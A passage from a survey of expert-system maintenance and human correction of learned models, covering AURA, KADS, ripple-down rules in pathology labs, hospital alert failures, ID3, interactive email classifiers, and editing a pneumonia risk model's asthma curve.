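| Biology | 44 | over 70% | 47% |
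| Chemistry | 67 | 73% | 18% |
| Physics | 78 | over 70% | 36% |

The physics figure of 36% comes from a chart; the accompanying text gives more than 40%. The chemist had fitted the knowledge base too closely to the known questions, and some new questions required procedures that AURA could not represent. People who write rules by hand can evidently overfit to their examples, as a learning program can.

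Nine newcomers, mostly graduate students and graduates, then encoded the same material, three in each subject. They had 20 hours of training and about 120 hours to do the encoding. The physics newcomers did worse than the physics expert. The chemistry newcomers did about as well as the chemistry expert, but the expert's score was so low that the comparison means little. One biology newcomer scored 21% on a set of questions chosen to suit AURA, and 60% after another 180 hours of work. The biology expert reached 60% in 120 hours, but had already spent about 600 hours encoding the same pages.

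The best biology result came from three biologists in India who divided the work and discussed it. They answered 75% of all the new questions, compared with 47% for SRI's expert. Their working conditions differed too much from the expert's to credit teamwork alone, but the result shows that biologists outside the original project could do the work.

The writers could not enter diagrams directly and had to describe their contents in other ways. AURA also could not express step-by-step procedures, such as balancing a chemical equation, or simulate a process. It lacked qualitative reasoning, and physicists had particular difficulty with forces. No individual expert scored above 80%, even on questions they had seen in advance.

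AURA made knowledge easier to acquire, but the people asking it questions still had to supply the common sense. Xconomy's *Vulcan’s “Digital Aristotle” Moves Toward Vision of Computers that Answer Scientific Questions* (2008) reports an example from Mark Greaves of Vulcan. If a question says that an alien drops a rock from a wall, the system cannot work out how long the rock takes to fall, because it cannot handle the mention of the alien. AURA's four-hour training course taught questioners to remove such details and restate the question in simplified English. The questioners also knew the correct answers, so Gunning and colleagues regard their scores as an upper bound for ordinary users.

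### Can rules hold expertise at all?

Lenat blamed brittleness on missing knowledge, but the fault might lie in explicit rules themselves, as Dreyfus argued and some readers of Polanyi concluded. Cheng (2026) makes a recent version of this argument in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*. If a set of readable rules could describe everything a large language model does, those rules would amount to an expert system. But expert systems are weaker than language models, so Cheng concludes that no such rules can exist and that the most valuable abilities must lie in what rules leave out. Cheng attributes this to skills in which every quantity depends continuously on the others, as the angle of a butcher's wrist depends on the gap between the bones and the force of the last cut.

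The argument has a gap because its premise about weakness is based on the expert systems people have built, while its conclusion covers every possible set of rules. A complete set might exist but be far too large for anyone to write or read. That may be nearly as discouraging for an editor, but rules might still capture a useful part of the skill.

The computer scientist John McCarthy (1996) makes the narrower criticism that an expert-system rule holds a fact only as part of one procedure. A person who knows that colliding objects often make a noise can use this fact to make a noise, avoid one or explain one, or to expect a dog to bark when an intruder steps on gravel. On this view, the remedy is still explicit knowledge, but stated in a form that serves many purposes.

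The systems that worked in narrow fields, such as XCON, MYCIN and some long-lived pathology programs, count against the strongest version of the objection. Bobrow and colleagues recommend tasks like these, which are bounded and routine and take an expert an hour or two. They call a task that depends mainly on common sense a "tar pit", and also warn against tasks that need complicated spatial or causal reasoning. Much of AURA's difficulty with physics and chemistry came from the kinds of problems they advised builders to avoid.

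In these fields the rules usually took discrete, named facts as input, such as a part number or the result of a stain. The Dipmeter Advisor, which the oil-services company Schlumberger built to interpret borehole measurements, had to start from continuous signals. Separate programs analysed the signals and identified features, which the rules then interpreted together with the local geology. This fits a limited form of Cheng's view, in which rules are poor at perception but can express much of the reasoning that follows it.

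Xerox's Pride helped engineers design the paper path in copiers. Its builders assumed that some design knowledge would always be missing, so when a design broke a constraint and the stored advice did not lead to an acceptable change, Pride prompted the engineer for guidance. This works only if a constraint detects the problem, and MYCIN had no constraint that a cholera case would have violated.

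## Designing for maintenance, 1985 to the present: task models and ripple-down rules

From the mid-1980s, researchers who wanted expert systems to cost less to maintain took opposite approaches to missing knowledge, a problem Pride's builders had planned for. Some thought engineers should first model how experts do a task, then give every piece of knowledge a place in that model. Others thought no model would stay adequate for long, so adding a rule after each mistake had to be quick and safe.

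Both camps were responding to the same problem. Adding a rule to an ordinary knowledge base is easy, but *A trade-off between domain knowledge and problem-solving method* (Compton, Ramadan and colleagues, 1998) points out that the addition invariably affected the system's existing behavior. Ten years later, *Tool Support for Finding and Preventing Faults in Rule Bases* (Zacharias, 2008) still started from the contradiction that people think rule bases are simple to create, while developers find them hard to debug.

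### Modelling the task before writing rules

KADS, which a European project led from the University of Amsterdam developed in the 1980s, was probably the most influential of the modelling methods. Wielinga, Schreiber and Breuker described it in 1992. It divides expertise into four layers, which for a program that comments on thyroid tests might contain the following:

- The domain layer holds facts about the field, such as that a failing thyroid gland usually raises the level of TSH, the hormone that stimulates it.
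- The inference layer lists the basic steps of reasoning, such as turning a measured number into "high" or "low" and finding disorders that would explain the result. It mentions no particular disease.
- The task layer puts those steps in order.
- The strategic layer governs the choice of plan, for example when a result is missing.

An engineer building a new diagnostic system could take the inference and task layers from a library and fill in only the domain layer. This extended Clancey's separation of medical knowledge from strategy. Digital designed RIME with a similar aim for configuration. CommonKADS, the successor to KADS, kept domain, inference and task knowledge and added models of the organisation, the people and programs involved, and the communication between them.

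The layers should make some changes easier. A new laboratory test affects only the domain layer, and a change in the order of reasoning affects only the task layer. But rules within the domain layer can still interfere with each other, and most of XCON's yearly changes probably concerned domain knowledge.

Role-limiting tools took the idea further by fixing the method of reasoning in advance, so that the expert supplies only the kinds of knowledge the method needs. *Knowledge-acquisition tools with explicit problem-solving models* (Birmingham and Klinker, 1993) reviews such tools as a common response to the demands that expert systems place on engineers and experts. Sandra Marcus and John McDermott built one of these tools, SALT, which used a method called propose and revise to design elevators. An engineer supplied three kinds of knowledge: how to calculate a value, what limits the value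 must respect, and what to change if it breaks a limit. The engineer did not have to work out when the program would use each piece.

Compton and colleagues object that these categories come from the method, not the task. An elevator engineer who knows that a cable is too thin for a load simply knows which cable to choose. The knowledge becomes a "constraint" only because the program responds to a violation by jumping to a different design. They also cite Zdrahal and Motta, who found that propose and revise could be poor at finding solutions even with these jumps.

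There is little evidence that modelling lowered costs. In the Sisyphus projects, research groups published solutions to the same problems, such as allocating offices and designing an elevator. Readers could compare the models, but nobody had to maintain the systems for years. In an experiment that Corbridge, Major and Shadbolt reported in *Models Exposed* (1995), people extracted medical knowledge from interview transcripts. Those guided by a KADS model of diagnosis found less than those with no model. This is evidence against the claim that a model helps people gather knowledge, but the experiment did not cover maintenance. Menzies concluded in *Assessing Responses to Situated Cognition* (1996) that the field still needed an experiment to find out whether its tools, including ripple-down rules, worked.

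### Reasons that hold only in context

Ripple-down rules came out of maintaining GARVAN-ES1, a program that added clinical comments to thyroid test reports. The Garvan Institute of Medical Research in Sydney used it routinely from 1984, and it produced about 6,000 interpretations a year. It was one of the first four medical expert systems to enter routine use (Richards, 2009, *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research*).

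Paul Compton, who maintained it, recalls in *Situated cognition and knowledge acquisition research* (2013) that the knowledge base doubled in size in four years while accuracy rose from 96% to 99.7%. At 6,000 reports a year, the number of wrong reports fell from about 240 a year to about 18. The last few per cent of cases had therefore taken as many rules as all the rest, much as special situations had for R1. By the early 1990s the program had some 650 rules for 60 diagnoses and had become hard to change, and a day of work added about two rules.

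Compton and Jansen argued from this experience that experts justify their decisions as correct but never report how they reach them. The justification depends on who is asking and which alternatives are under discussion. It is accurate and adequate in that context, but causes trouble when an engineer writes it down as a general rule.

"Never" is too strong for evidence from one program, and the card-sorting experiment that Ericsson and Simon cite is a counterexample. But the practical proposal requires only a much weaker claim. *Situated cognition and knowledge acquisition research* restates the theory as the claim that people can at least tell one concrete situation from another and point to a difference. An expert can do this even when their stated reason is not the real cause of the decision, and a computer can check that the difference exists.

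### Four thyroid reports

*Induction of Ripple-Down Rules Applied to Modeling Large Databases* (Gaines and Compton, 1995) includes four patients' reports from a reconstruction of GARVAN-ES1. All four have low T3, a thyroid hormone, and low FTI, an estimate of how much active thyroxine is in the blood. The table shows three of the other recorded attributes and gives the diagnoses as the program's code numbers.

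| Report | TSH | Patient sick | Hypothyroidism noted | Correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | normal | yes | no | 32 |
| 25 | high | no | no | 11 |
| 41 | high | yes | no | 15 |
| 79 | missing | yes | yes | 14 |

Suppose an engineer keeps the rules in a flat list and the program uses the first one that matches. The reports arrive in order:

1. For report 2, the engineer writes "if T3 and FTI are low, then 32".
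2. Report 25 also gets 32. The expert says it should be 11 because TSH is high, so the engineer puts "if TSH is high, then 11" at the top. Report 2 has normal TSH and still comes out right.
3. Report 41 gets 11. The expert says it should be 15 because the patient is sick, and "if the patient is sick, then 15" goes to the top. Report 41 is now right, but the patient in report 2 is sick too, so that report changes from 32 to 15.
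4. Report 79 gets 15 for the same reason. The expert says it should be 14 because the request notes hypothyroidism, and another rule goes to the top. Report 79 is now right and report 2 is still wrong.

The expert gave a good reason in the third step. The expert was asked why report 41 differed from report 25, and didn't need to mention high TSH because both reports had it. The engineer lost that context by writing the reason as a rule for all patients. Rerunning report 2 would have revealed the error, and the engineer could have fixed it by adding high TSH as a condition. With 650 rules, though, finding the right condition and where to put it takes much longer.

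With ripple-down rules, the program keeps the context. It stores each report with the rule that the report led to, and adds every correction as an exception to the rule that went wrong:

- Rule 2: if T3 and FTI are low, then 32.
  - Exception, rule 25: if TSH is high, then 11.
    - Exception, rule 41: if the patient is sick, then 15.
  - Exception, rule 79, which the program tries only if rule 25 does not apply: if TSH is missing, hypothyroidism is noted and the patient is sick, then 14.

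When report 41 arrives, rules 2 and 25 apply and the program gives 11. The expert rejects this and enters 15. The program displays report 41 next to report 25, the case stored with the faulty rule, and marks where they differ. The differences are sickness, an attribute called "ovulatory", and a borderline TSH reading. The expert picks sickness, and the program attaches the new rule beneath rule 25.

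The rule about sick patients no longer affects report 2. The report's TSH is normal, so rule 25 fails and the program never reaches that rule. Rule 79 also fails, because TSH is not missing, and the answer remains 32. The expert gave the same reason as before, "because the patient is sick", but this time it could not cause errors in cases it wasn't about.

For report 79, the program compared the new case with report 2. The expert chose the missing TSH and the noted hypothyroidism as conditions for the rule, and also included sickness, although both patients were sick. The expert decides how general to make the rule and can include extra conditions, as long as at least one condition distinguishes the two reports.

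In the pure form of the method, nobody edits or deletes rules. A new rule can change the conclusion only for cases that would otherwise have ended at the rule it corrects, so the expert has to think only about those cases. This strictly limits where side effects can occur, but it does not rule them out. Suppose that before report 41, another sick patient with high TSH had received diagnosis 11 and the expert had agreed. Nobody wrote a rule for that report, so the program did not store it. Rule 41 will now give the next such patient diagnosis 15, and no comparison with stored reports will alert the expert to the change.

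### Several conclusions and reused rules

The version above gives one conclusion per case, but a blood test report may need separate comments on the thyroid, the liver and cholesterol. In multiple-classification ripple-down rules, the program follows every branch whose conditions hold and reports the last conclusion on each. Many stored cases can then reach a new rule, so the program shows them to the expert one at a time, and the expert adds conditions until the rule excludes all the cases that should keep their old conclusions. Compton and colleagues report that even when up to 600 stored cases might reach a rule, the expert needed to see only two or three before the conditions were precise enough.

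Each rule applies only within its own branch, so an expert may have to write the same rule several times. When a case can have several conclusions, the same mistake can also appear in more than one place and need a patch in each. In simulations, there was less repetition than critics expected, and commercial versions can automatically copy a patch to every rule that produces the same mistake.

Researchers have tried to remove the repetition by letting rules share definitions. In nested ripple-down rules, an expert defines a concept once, as its own small tree, and uses it as a condition elsewhere. Richards reports that this brought back part of the old difficulty, because changing one concept can change the meaning of others. A version for call centres let several people edit existing rules and cases. After an hour's training and seven hours of adding knowledge, its users had covered about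 15% of 5,000 daily cases, but nobody knew whether the system would stay easy to maintain as it grew.

According to Compton and colleagues, any device that makes a piece of knowledge apply more widely, such as an intermediate concept or a reusable method, saves writing but increases the number of cases in which the knowledge can be wrong. The developers of KADS accepted that risk for the sake of reuse. Ripple-down rules reduce the risk but require more writing, which makes sense only if each rule takes very little effort to write.

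They tested how well this would work on a design task, choosing the components and conditions of a method for separating the charged substances in a sample. The program proposes what it can, feeds those choices back in as facts and runs again until the method is complete. If a choice is wrong or missing, the expert adds a rule. The program has no procedure for switching to another design. They call the results surprisingly good, though the test covered only one branch of the technique and one of the world's leading specialists wrote the rules.

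### PEIRS and the laboratories that followed

PEIRS, the first ripple-down system in routine use, commented on chemical pathology reports at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney from 1991 to 1995. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*, an appendix to a 2021 book by Compton and Byeong Kang, reports that it had about 2,000 rules. A trainee pathologist added all but about 200 of them after the system had gone into use. After the initial setup, the trainee worked without a knowledge engineer. PEIRS supplied comments for about 100 of the laboratory's roughly 500 daily reports, and a pathologist checked them. Compton and colleagues give a count of about 2,400 rules, which at roughly three minutes each took 120 hours to add.

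PEIRS stopped running when the hospital installed a new computer system that could not send cases to another program and receive comments back. The rules had not failed and were easy to maintain, but they depended on a connection that someone else controlled.

Members of the PEIRS group then founded Pacific Knowledge Systems, now called Beamtree, to sell the method to laboratories. Pathologists learn it in a few days and write the rules themselves. *Experience with Ripple-Down Rules* (Compton and three colleagues, 2006) reports that one laboratory added more than 16,000 rules in 29 months. The median time to add a rule was a minute or two, so the work would have taken roughly 10 to 20 hours a month.

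Another knowledge base reached 3,000 rules over eight years. Its pathologists spent about 28 hours adding rules in the first year and about 10 hours or less in each later year. That is at most about 98 hours in total, or two minutes per rule, which is consistent with the median. Compton, Peters and colleagues (2011) studied the company's logs in *Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition*. They found that experts kept adding knowledge for years, and that their speed did not depend on how large or old the knowledge base was.

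XCON had needed a group of a dozen people, but this is not a fair comparison of methods. A pathology comment is a single conclusion from given facts, while XCON's rules depended on one another's results. Ripple-down rules are also small, with 1.3 conditions on average in the thyroid reconstruction, compared with at least six in R1's PUT-UB-MODULE-6.

Before opening the rule editor, a pathologist has already read the report, noticed that the comment is wrong and usually thought of the reason. The minute or two also leaves out this work, and covers only selecting the features on the screen. That may be reasonable when the pathologist would have checked the report anyway, but a laboratory that reviewed reports only to improve the rules would have to count the reading time too.

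Most of these figures come from people with a stake in the method. Compton helped invent it and discloses a small shareholding in the company, which supplied the data. The logs record rules and minutes, but not how often the comments were right. No one appears to have compared an ordinary rule base with a ripple-down one in two similar laboratories over several years. Still, Richards notes that customers' knowledge bases kept growing after the company began to charge for each use, which is some evidence that customers did not find maintenance a burden.

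### Rules from an expert and rules from an algorithm

A learning algorithm can also produce ripple-down rules, given enough cases with known diagnoses. Gaines and Compton's program, Induct, chooses the most common diagnosis in the data and looks for the conditions that best pick it out. It then repeats the process on the cases the rule covers but misdiagnoses, and on the cases the rule doesn't cover. They compared Induct with earlier results on the same 9,514 thyroid cases, using 8,000 to build the rules and 1,514 to test them.

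| Source of the rules | Number of rules | Errors on test cases |
|---|---|---|
| Expert, one case at a time | 550 | 2.8% |
| ID3, a decision-tree algorithm | 502 | 2.71% |
| Induct | 195 | 2.31% |

The expert and Induct differ by about seven test cases, too few to prefer either on accuracy. Induct's rule set is smaller than the expert's, but by less than it appears. When Induct used all 9,514 cases, it took 154 seconds and needed 478 conditions in total, compared with the expert's 731. The expert wrote each rule in response to a single mistake, whereas Induct could use every case to choose its rules.

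Induct needed thousands of cases labelled with the correct diagnosis, which a new system lacks. It could also use only the attributes already in the database. Experts at St Vincent's added new attributes as they wrote rules, including some that no algorithm could have derived from the existing data. Gaines and Compton therefore suggest that people write the early rules and an algorithm condenses them later.

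An IBM project on Indian street addresses suggests that human rules can also work better on data unlike the training data. On addresses from the same area as the training data, ripple-down rules did about as well as a decision tree, a statistical sequence model and a commercial tool. They did much better on addresses from all over India, presumably because their writer knew what an address should look like. One of the builders of PEIRS introduced the method at IBM, so this evidence is not entirely independent either.

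Both kinds of rule need maintenance to stay accurate. Gaines and Compton divided 43,472 thyroid cases from 1979 to 1990 into eight successive periods and induced rules from each. Rules from the earliest period were wrong on 4.3% of cases in the next one and on 12.3% in the last. Errors rose as the patients, the tests and the record-keeping changed. Some of that change came from new hospital procedures in 1984, when development of the expert system began.

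The two sources of rules can also be layered. *Paul Compton's home page* describes projects in which ripple-down rules sit on top of another program, which may be a learned model. The program's output stands unless a rule gives a different conclusion for that case. A person can correct a learned model's output this way, one exception at a time, without examining or editing the model.

### What the method needs

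An expert can separate two cases only by something in the record. Two identical reports may need different comments because the patient's doctor mentioned something by telephone, but no rule can distinguish them until someone adds a new attribute. The method suits conclusions that an expert can pick from a list or type in a sentence. Erudine, a British company, used it to replace old business software by having analysts write rules that reproduced the software's output. Compton and Kang speculate that some of those outputs were so complex that constructing them took far more work than choosing the rules' conditions. The company reportedly failed because customers did not pay their debts.

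Ripple-down rules also need a promoter. In every industrial application that Compton and Kang know of, except a workflow program called YAWL, someone who had already worked with the method had pushed for it. In spreading through personal contact, the method resembles the lasers that Collins studied. Its simplicity may also be hard to appreciate from a description, which is the reason Compton gives for the worked examples in the book.

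Above all, ripple-down rules improve only when an expert looks at a conclusion and disagrees with it, so brittleness is a danger here too. *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* (1996) describes an attempt to make the program flag unfamiliar cases for an expert. One version recorded the range of values seen in earlier cases for each conclusion. If a new case had a value outside that range, the program warned the pathologist that the conclusion might be wrong. These checks required some domain knowledge, such as not to check the "ovulatory" attribute in men.

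This kind of warning addresses MYCIN's problem with the cholera patient, because it depends on how unfamiliar the case is and needs no rule about the disease. It works only for attributes in the record, and it has to be rare enough that people still read it.

### Hospital alerts that failed unnoticed

Many hospitals' electronic record systems contain rules that remind doctors to order a test or warn them about a drug. Doctors see an alert when it appears, but usually nobody reviews the patients for whom none appeared. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, investigated four failures at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston:

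- A reminder to test thyroid function in patients on the heart drug amiodarone stopped working after the drug's internal code changed in another system.
- A reminder to test young children for lead stopped after someone edited the rule by accident.
- A software upgrade set off many spurious alerts.
- A fault in an outside drug classification led to suggestions of drugs such as aspirin for patients who were already taking one.

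The amiodarone reminder faded slowly, because patients who had started the drug earlier still had the old code in their records, so there was no sudden change for doctors to notice. Wright and colleagues also surveyed 29 hospital information officers, of whom 27 had experienced at least one malfunction and about two thirds experienced them at least once a year. The sample is small, and officers who had seen such failures may have been more willing to answer.

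*Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) collected 68 malfunctions. The most frequent causes were mistakes in building a rule, mistakes in conceiving it, and new codes or terms that the rule did not include. Most were found through user reports, so the collection probably contains too few silent malfunctions. Researchers have since had language models review alert rules. *Using AI-generated suggestions from ChatGPT to optimize clinical decision support* (Liu, Wright and colleagues, 2023) had clinicians rate 36 suggestions from ChatGPT and 29 from human experts for improving seven alerts. ChatGPT wrote 9 of the 20 highest-scoring suggestions, but the clinicians would have accepted few of its suggestions without changes.

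Ripple-down rules would have prevented some of these failures, because nobody edits existing rules and so an accidental edit cannot silence one. But they would not have prevented the amiodarone failure, where the drug's code changed and the rule stayed the same. Rerunning stored cases would not have revealed the problem either, since stored patients carry the old code and would still have triggered the reminder. To find it, someone would have had to try the rule on a new patient or track how often each alert appeared.

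At St Vincent's, a pathologist who checked every comment could also catch faults of this kind. That protection has weakened as laboratories have come to trust their rules. Pacific Knowledge Systems reports that its customers issue over 80% of patient-specific reports without a person checking them.

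## Experts correcting learned predictors, 1980 to the present

With ripple-down rules, an expert still had to choose the conditions of every rule. Around 1980, other researchers began asking experts for examples and having an algorithm learn the rules from them. Later, experts also corrected what the algorithm had learned. The programs in this work are predictors, which make one judgement about a case, such as a patient's risk of dying. Unlike an irrigation policy, they do not have to act again in the situation that results.

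### Rules from examples

According to Quinlan's *Induction of Decision Trees* (1986), interviews with experts typically produced a few rules per working day, while a complex task could need thousands. Donald Michie, a computer scientist at Edinburgh, promoted induction, the derivation of rules from examples, as a way around this. As a test, he set the hard problem of deciding from patterns on a chessboard whether the side with a knight would lose to the side with a rook within a given number of moves. Quinlan responded with ID3, an algorithm that builds decision trees.

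Quinlan explains ID3 with 14 Saturday mornings, 9 of which suit some unnamed activity. The data give the outlook, temperature, humidity and wind for each. ID3 measures how uncertain the answer is in a group with p suitable and n unsuitable mornings:

I(p, n) = −(p/(p+n)) log₂(p/(p+n)) − (n/(p+n)) log₂(n/(p+n))

The result is 0 if all the mornings have the same answer and 1 if they are evenly split. For 9 suitable mornings and 5 unsuitable ones, it is 0.940. ID3 then splits the mornings by each attribute in turn and averages the uncertainty left in the groups. All four overcast mornings are suitable, as are two of the five sunny ones and three of the five rainy ones, so splitting by outlook reduces the uncertainty by 0.246. Humidity reduces it by 0.151, wind by 0.048 and temperature by 0.029. The tree therefore starts with outlook, and ID3 repeats the procedure within each group. Humidity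 separates the suitable sunny mornings from the unsuitable ones, and wind does the same for the rainy mornings. Temperature does not appear in the finished tree.

Rules induced from examples could be more accurate than an expert's own. In 1980, Ryszard Michalski and Richard Chilausky compared the two on soybean diseases. Rules induced from 290 diagnosed plants ranked the correct disease first for about 98% of 340 other plants, compared with about 72% for rules taken from a plant pathologist.

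But someone still has to choose the attributes. Two of Quinlan's mornings are rainy, mild and humid, and only the calm one is suitable. If nobody had recorded the wind, the two would look identical, and Quinlan calls attributes that can't tell them apart inadequate. An expert who knows that wind matters has to mention it before anyone collects the data, so the result again depends on what the expert pays attention to.

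Someone also has to choose the examples. Past records reflect how often each kind of case occurs, but they may omit rare ones. An expert can put together a teaching set that includes rare cases, but only those the expert thinks of. MYCIN's builders had the same difficulty foreseeing a cholera patient. Induction thus moved the bottleneck from stating rules to choosing features and examples. This often helped, because experts find it easier to judge a case than to explain how they judge cases. Quinlan cites a letter reporting that a tree-building program had helped Westinghouse raise revenue from nuclear fuel enrichment by over ten million dollars a year.

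Choosing features is still slow. According to *Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models* (2026), a usable medical predictor normally requires a long collaboration between clinicians and data scientists. The paper gives part of this work to an AI agent, which proposes medical concepts based on phrases in clinical notes. Without expert guidance, the agent may settle on concepts that are too simple or that clinicians would not find credible.

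### Explaining a mistake to an email sorter

*Interacting Meaningfully with Machine Learning Systems* (Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues, 2009) investigated whether ordinary users could give an algorithm the reason for a label as well as the label itself. The study used 122 emails that an employee at the energy company Enron had filed in four folders. Algorithms sorted the emails again, and 13 students without a computer science background received printouts with an explanation of each choice. The explanation was a rule, a list of words that counted for or against the folder, or the most similar earlier email. The students could write whatever they liked on the printouts to improve the sorting.

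The students made 331 criticisms and suggestions. Just over half concerned which words the algorithm should use, and another 12% concerned how much weight a word should have. Some depended on information the algorithm did not have, such as the fact that a sender was the company's chairman. The students disagreed with the algorithm on 28% of the emails. Judged by the employee's own filing, they were right on 22% of all the emails and wrong on 6%.

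Stumpf and colleagues then put the comments about words into a classifier and tested it on 371 emails that neither the students nor the classifier had seen. For comparison, they trained the same kind of classifier on the students' corrected folders alone. They first turned each comment into a constraint, so that the classifier had to ignore any word a student had rejected and count any word a student had recommended in favour of the folder, more strongly than the best words the student had not picked. Accuracy was on average about 5% lower than with the corrected folders alone when the comments came from word lists, and about 3% lower when they came from similar emails. The word-list comments made the classifier worse for ten of the 13 students.

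Some comments were redundant because students tended to suggest obvious words that the classifier had already learned, such as "enron" for the folder of Enron news. Other constraints forced the classifier away from good settings it had found in the data.

The second method built a separate classifier from the words a student recommended. It assigned each email to the folder with the most recommended words in that email. This classifier and the ordinary one both classified unsorted mail, and the emails they placed most confidently became new training examples. With the word-list comments, accuracy rose for 11 of the 13 students, and the gains were largest where the corrected folders alone had left accuracy below 50%. With comments on similar emails, accuracy rose for only 7 of 12, and the average gain was not statistically significant.

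The same student advice did harm when the classifier was required to follow it and mostly helped when the classifier weighed it against other evidence. The study was small, with only 11 emails available for feedback in the two folders it tested, and the students never saw how their comments affected the classifier.

### When word edits helped and when labels were enough

*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) describes EluciDebug, a program that sorted messages about hockey and baseball. It displayed the words behind each prediction as bars. Users could add a word, remove one, or drag a bar up or down, and see the effect at once.

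The classifier estimates how likely a word is in a topic from its frequency there:

probability = (p + F) / (sum of p + sum of F)

F is the number of times the word has occurred in messages on the topic, p is a small added count, normally 1, and the sums cover all the words the classifier uses. Dragging a word's bar up increases its p, as if the word had occurred more often. Suppose the classifier uses ten words, which have occurred 40 times in total in hockey messages, and "stanley" accounts for 4 of those. Its probability is (1 + 4)/(10 + 40), or 10%. If the user raises p for "stanley" to 7, its probability becomes 11/56, or about 20%. As a small side effect, the increase in the total from 50 to 56 lowers every other word's probability in hockey by about a tenth.

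F grows as more labelled messages arrive, which would weaken the effect of the user's addition, so EluciDebug rescales p to keep the edit at its original strength. Users want a program to respect their corrections, but an edit preserved this way, like a hand-written rule, keeps its full strength even after it goes out of date.

Seventy-seven people with little or no programming experience took part in the experiment. Each started with ten labelled messages and 1,185 unlabelled ones, and had 30 minutes to make the predictions as accurate as possible. One group could only label messages, while people in the other could also edit words and averaged about 61 word edits each. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if the classifier finds most of the messages on a topic and is usually right when it assigns a message to that topic.

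| | Labels only (37 people) | Labels and word edits (40 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled, on average | 182 | 47 |
| F1 with the word list used in the session | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| F1 when trained afterwards on the labels, using every word | 0.94 | 0.87 |

In a study by Kulesza and colleagues, people who could edit the words a classifier used produced a better classifier, with fewer actions, than people who could only label messages. They also scored 52% higher on a test of how the classifier worked. But during the session, the classifier used only ten words unless a user added more. When the researchers removed that limit afterwards, the group that had only labelled messages had the better classifiers.

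In the last row, which leaves out the word edits, the second group's 47 labels gave a score of 0.87, slightly higher than the 0.85 achieved with all their edits and the short list. Editing words is therefore most useful when labelled examples are scarce, and even then an engineer should first check whether a less restricted classifier would make the edits unnecessary. The editing tools may also have distracted people from labelling, since three members of the second group labelled no messages.

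Kulesza and colleagues included an unlimited undo button because a user's corrections can make predictions worse. Undo helps only if the user notices that they have. It is easy to see that a hockey message is in the wrong folder, but a wrong prediction about a patient may go unnoticed for years, or forever.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a project on the cost of health care tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. The most accurate models were neural networks. Another program learned readable rules, one of which was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death.

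AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that the researchers showed the project's doctors the rule that asthma lowered a pneumonia patient's risk of death. After thinking it over, the doctors concluded that the rule probably reflected a true pattern in the data. They considered asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, so hospitals usually admitted patients with asthma at once, often directly to intensive care. This treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that sent them home because of their low predicted risk would take away the care that had made the risk low.

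In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues explain why the project rejected the neural networks. The networks had surely learned the same pattern, that asthma lowered the risk, and engineers knew several ways to correct it, but nobody could tell what else the networks had learned. For example, if pregnant women also received especially intensive care, a network might have learned that pregnancy was protective. The project chose logistic regression, which was less accurate but gave each feature one visible weight. It had also learned that asthma lowered the risk, but someone could change that weight.

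Caruana and colleagues returned to the data with a model that was both readable and accurate. A generalized additive model gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results:

score = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(heart rate) + …

The additive model's score is the logarithm of the odds of dying, and the model converts it to a probability with 1/(1 + e^(−score)). The model had curves for 46 features and ten terms for pairs of features, such as age and cancer. The training set had 9,847 patients and the test set had 4,352. Accuracy was measured as AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor. The additive model reached 0.857, compared with 0.846 for random forests, a method that combines many decision trees, and 0.843 for logistic regression.

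The model also learned that asthma lowers the risk. A baseline score of −2.2 corresponds to a risk of about 10%, and being 86 years old adds 0.35, which raises the risk to 13.6%. If asthma subtracts 0.4, the risk falls to 9.5%, and an 86-year-old with asthma appears slightly safer than the average patient. Without changing any other curve, a clinician can set the asthma term to zero, which brings the risk back to 13.6%, or redraw it so that asthma increases the risk.

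In the other curves, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to be protective, perhaps because those patients received early care too. Both patterns were candidates for repair, and the original researchers had not noticed either one.

### What one redrawn curve leaves behind

Editing the asthma curve leaves the other curves unchanged, but the algorithm fitted them all together. For example, wheezing is another of the 46 features, and many patients with asthma wheeze. If the model had raised their predicted risk for wheezing and lowered it for asthma, removing the reduction would leave nothing to offset the increase, and their predicted risk could become too high. If the model had instead attributed some of asthma's apparent protection to wheezing, part of the original error would remain after the edit.

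An engineer could also delete asthma from the data and retrain, but this can hide the problem. Caruana and colleagues point out that the curves for features correlated with asthma would change. Chronic lung disease might then appear even more protective, and the model would have no asthma curve to inspect.

The unedited model may also be right for another purpose. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls it a good model for a health insurer but says it needs repair before anyone uses it for treatment decisions. An insurer wants to know how patients will do with the usual care, and asthmatic patients do well with it, whereas a hospital deciding whom to admit needs to know how patients would do without that care. If an insurer took over the repaired model without knowing the reason for the edit, its predictions for asthmatic patients would be wrong.

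Accuracy on test data does not show whether the edit was right. The test patients came from the same hospitals and received the same care as the training patients, so a model that treats asthma as protective scores better on them. In an expert system, rerunning an old case with a known outcome could reveal a bad edit. Here the recorded outcomes fit the model's error, so rerunning old cases would make the repair look like a mistake. A direct test would involve sending home asthmatic patients who have pneumonia, which no hospital could justify. Caruana and colleagues do not report how the repaired model performed.

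The data also cannot supply the correct new value. The doctors were confident that untreated asthma increases the risk, but not about how much. The hospital has to ask a specialist for a number, and MYCIN's experts had found it difficult to provide numbers for certainty factors.

### GAM Changer

Wang, Kale and colleagues built GAM Changer, a program for editing these curves by hand, and described it in *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022). A user can select part of a curve and drag it, flatten it, replace it with a straight line, make it rise or fall steadily, or set it to zero. One panel shows an edit's effect on accuracy, and another lists the features in which the affected patients differ from the rest. The program saves each edit with a message explaining it, much as TEIRESIAS stored the reason for a new rule.

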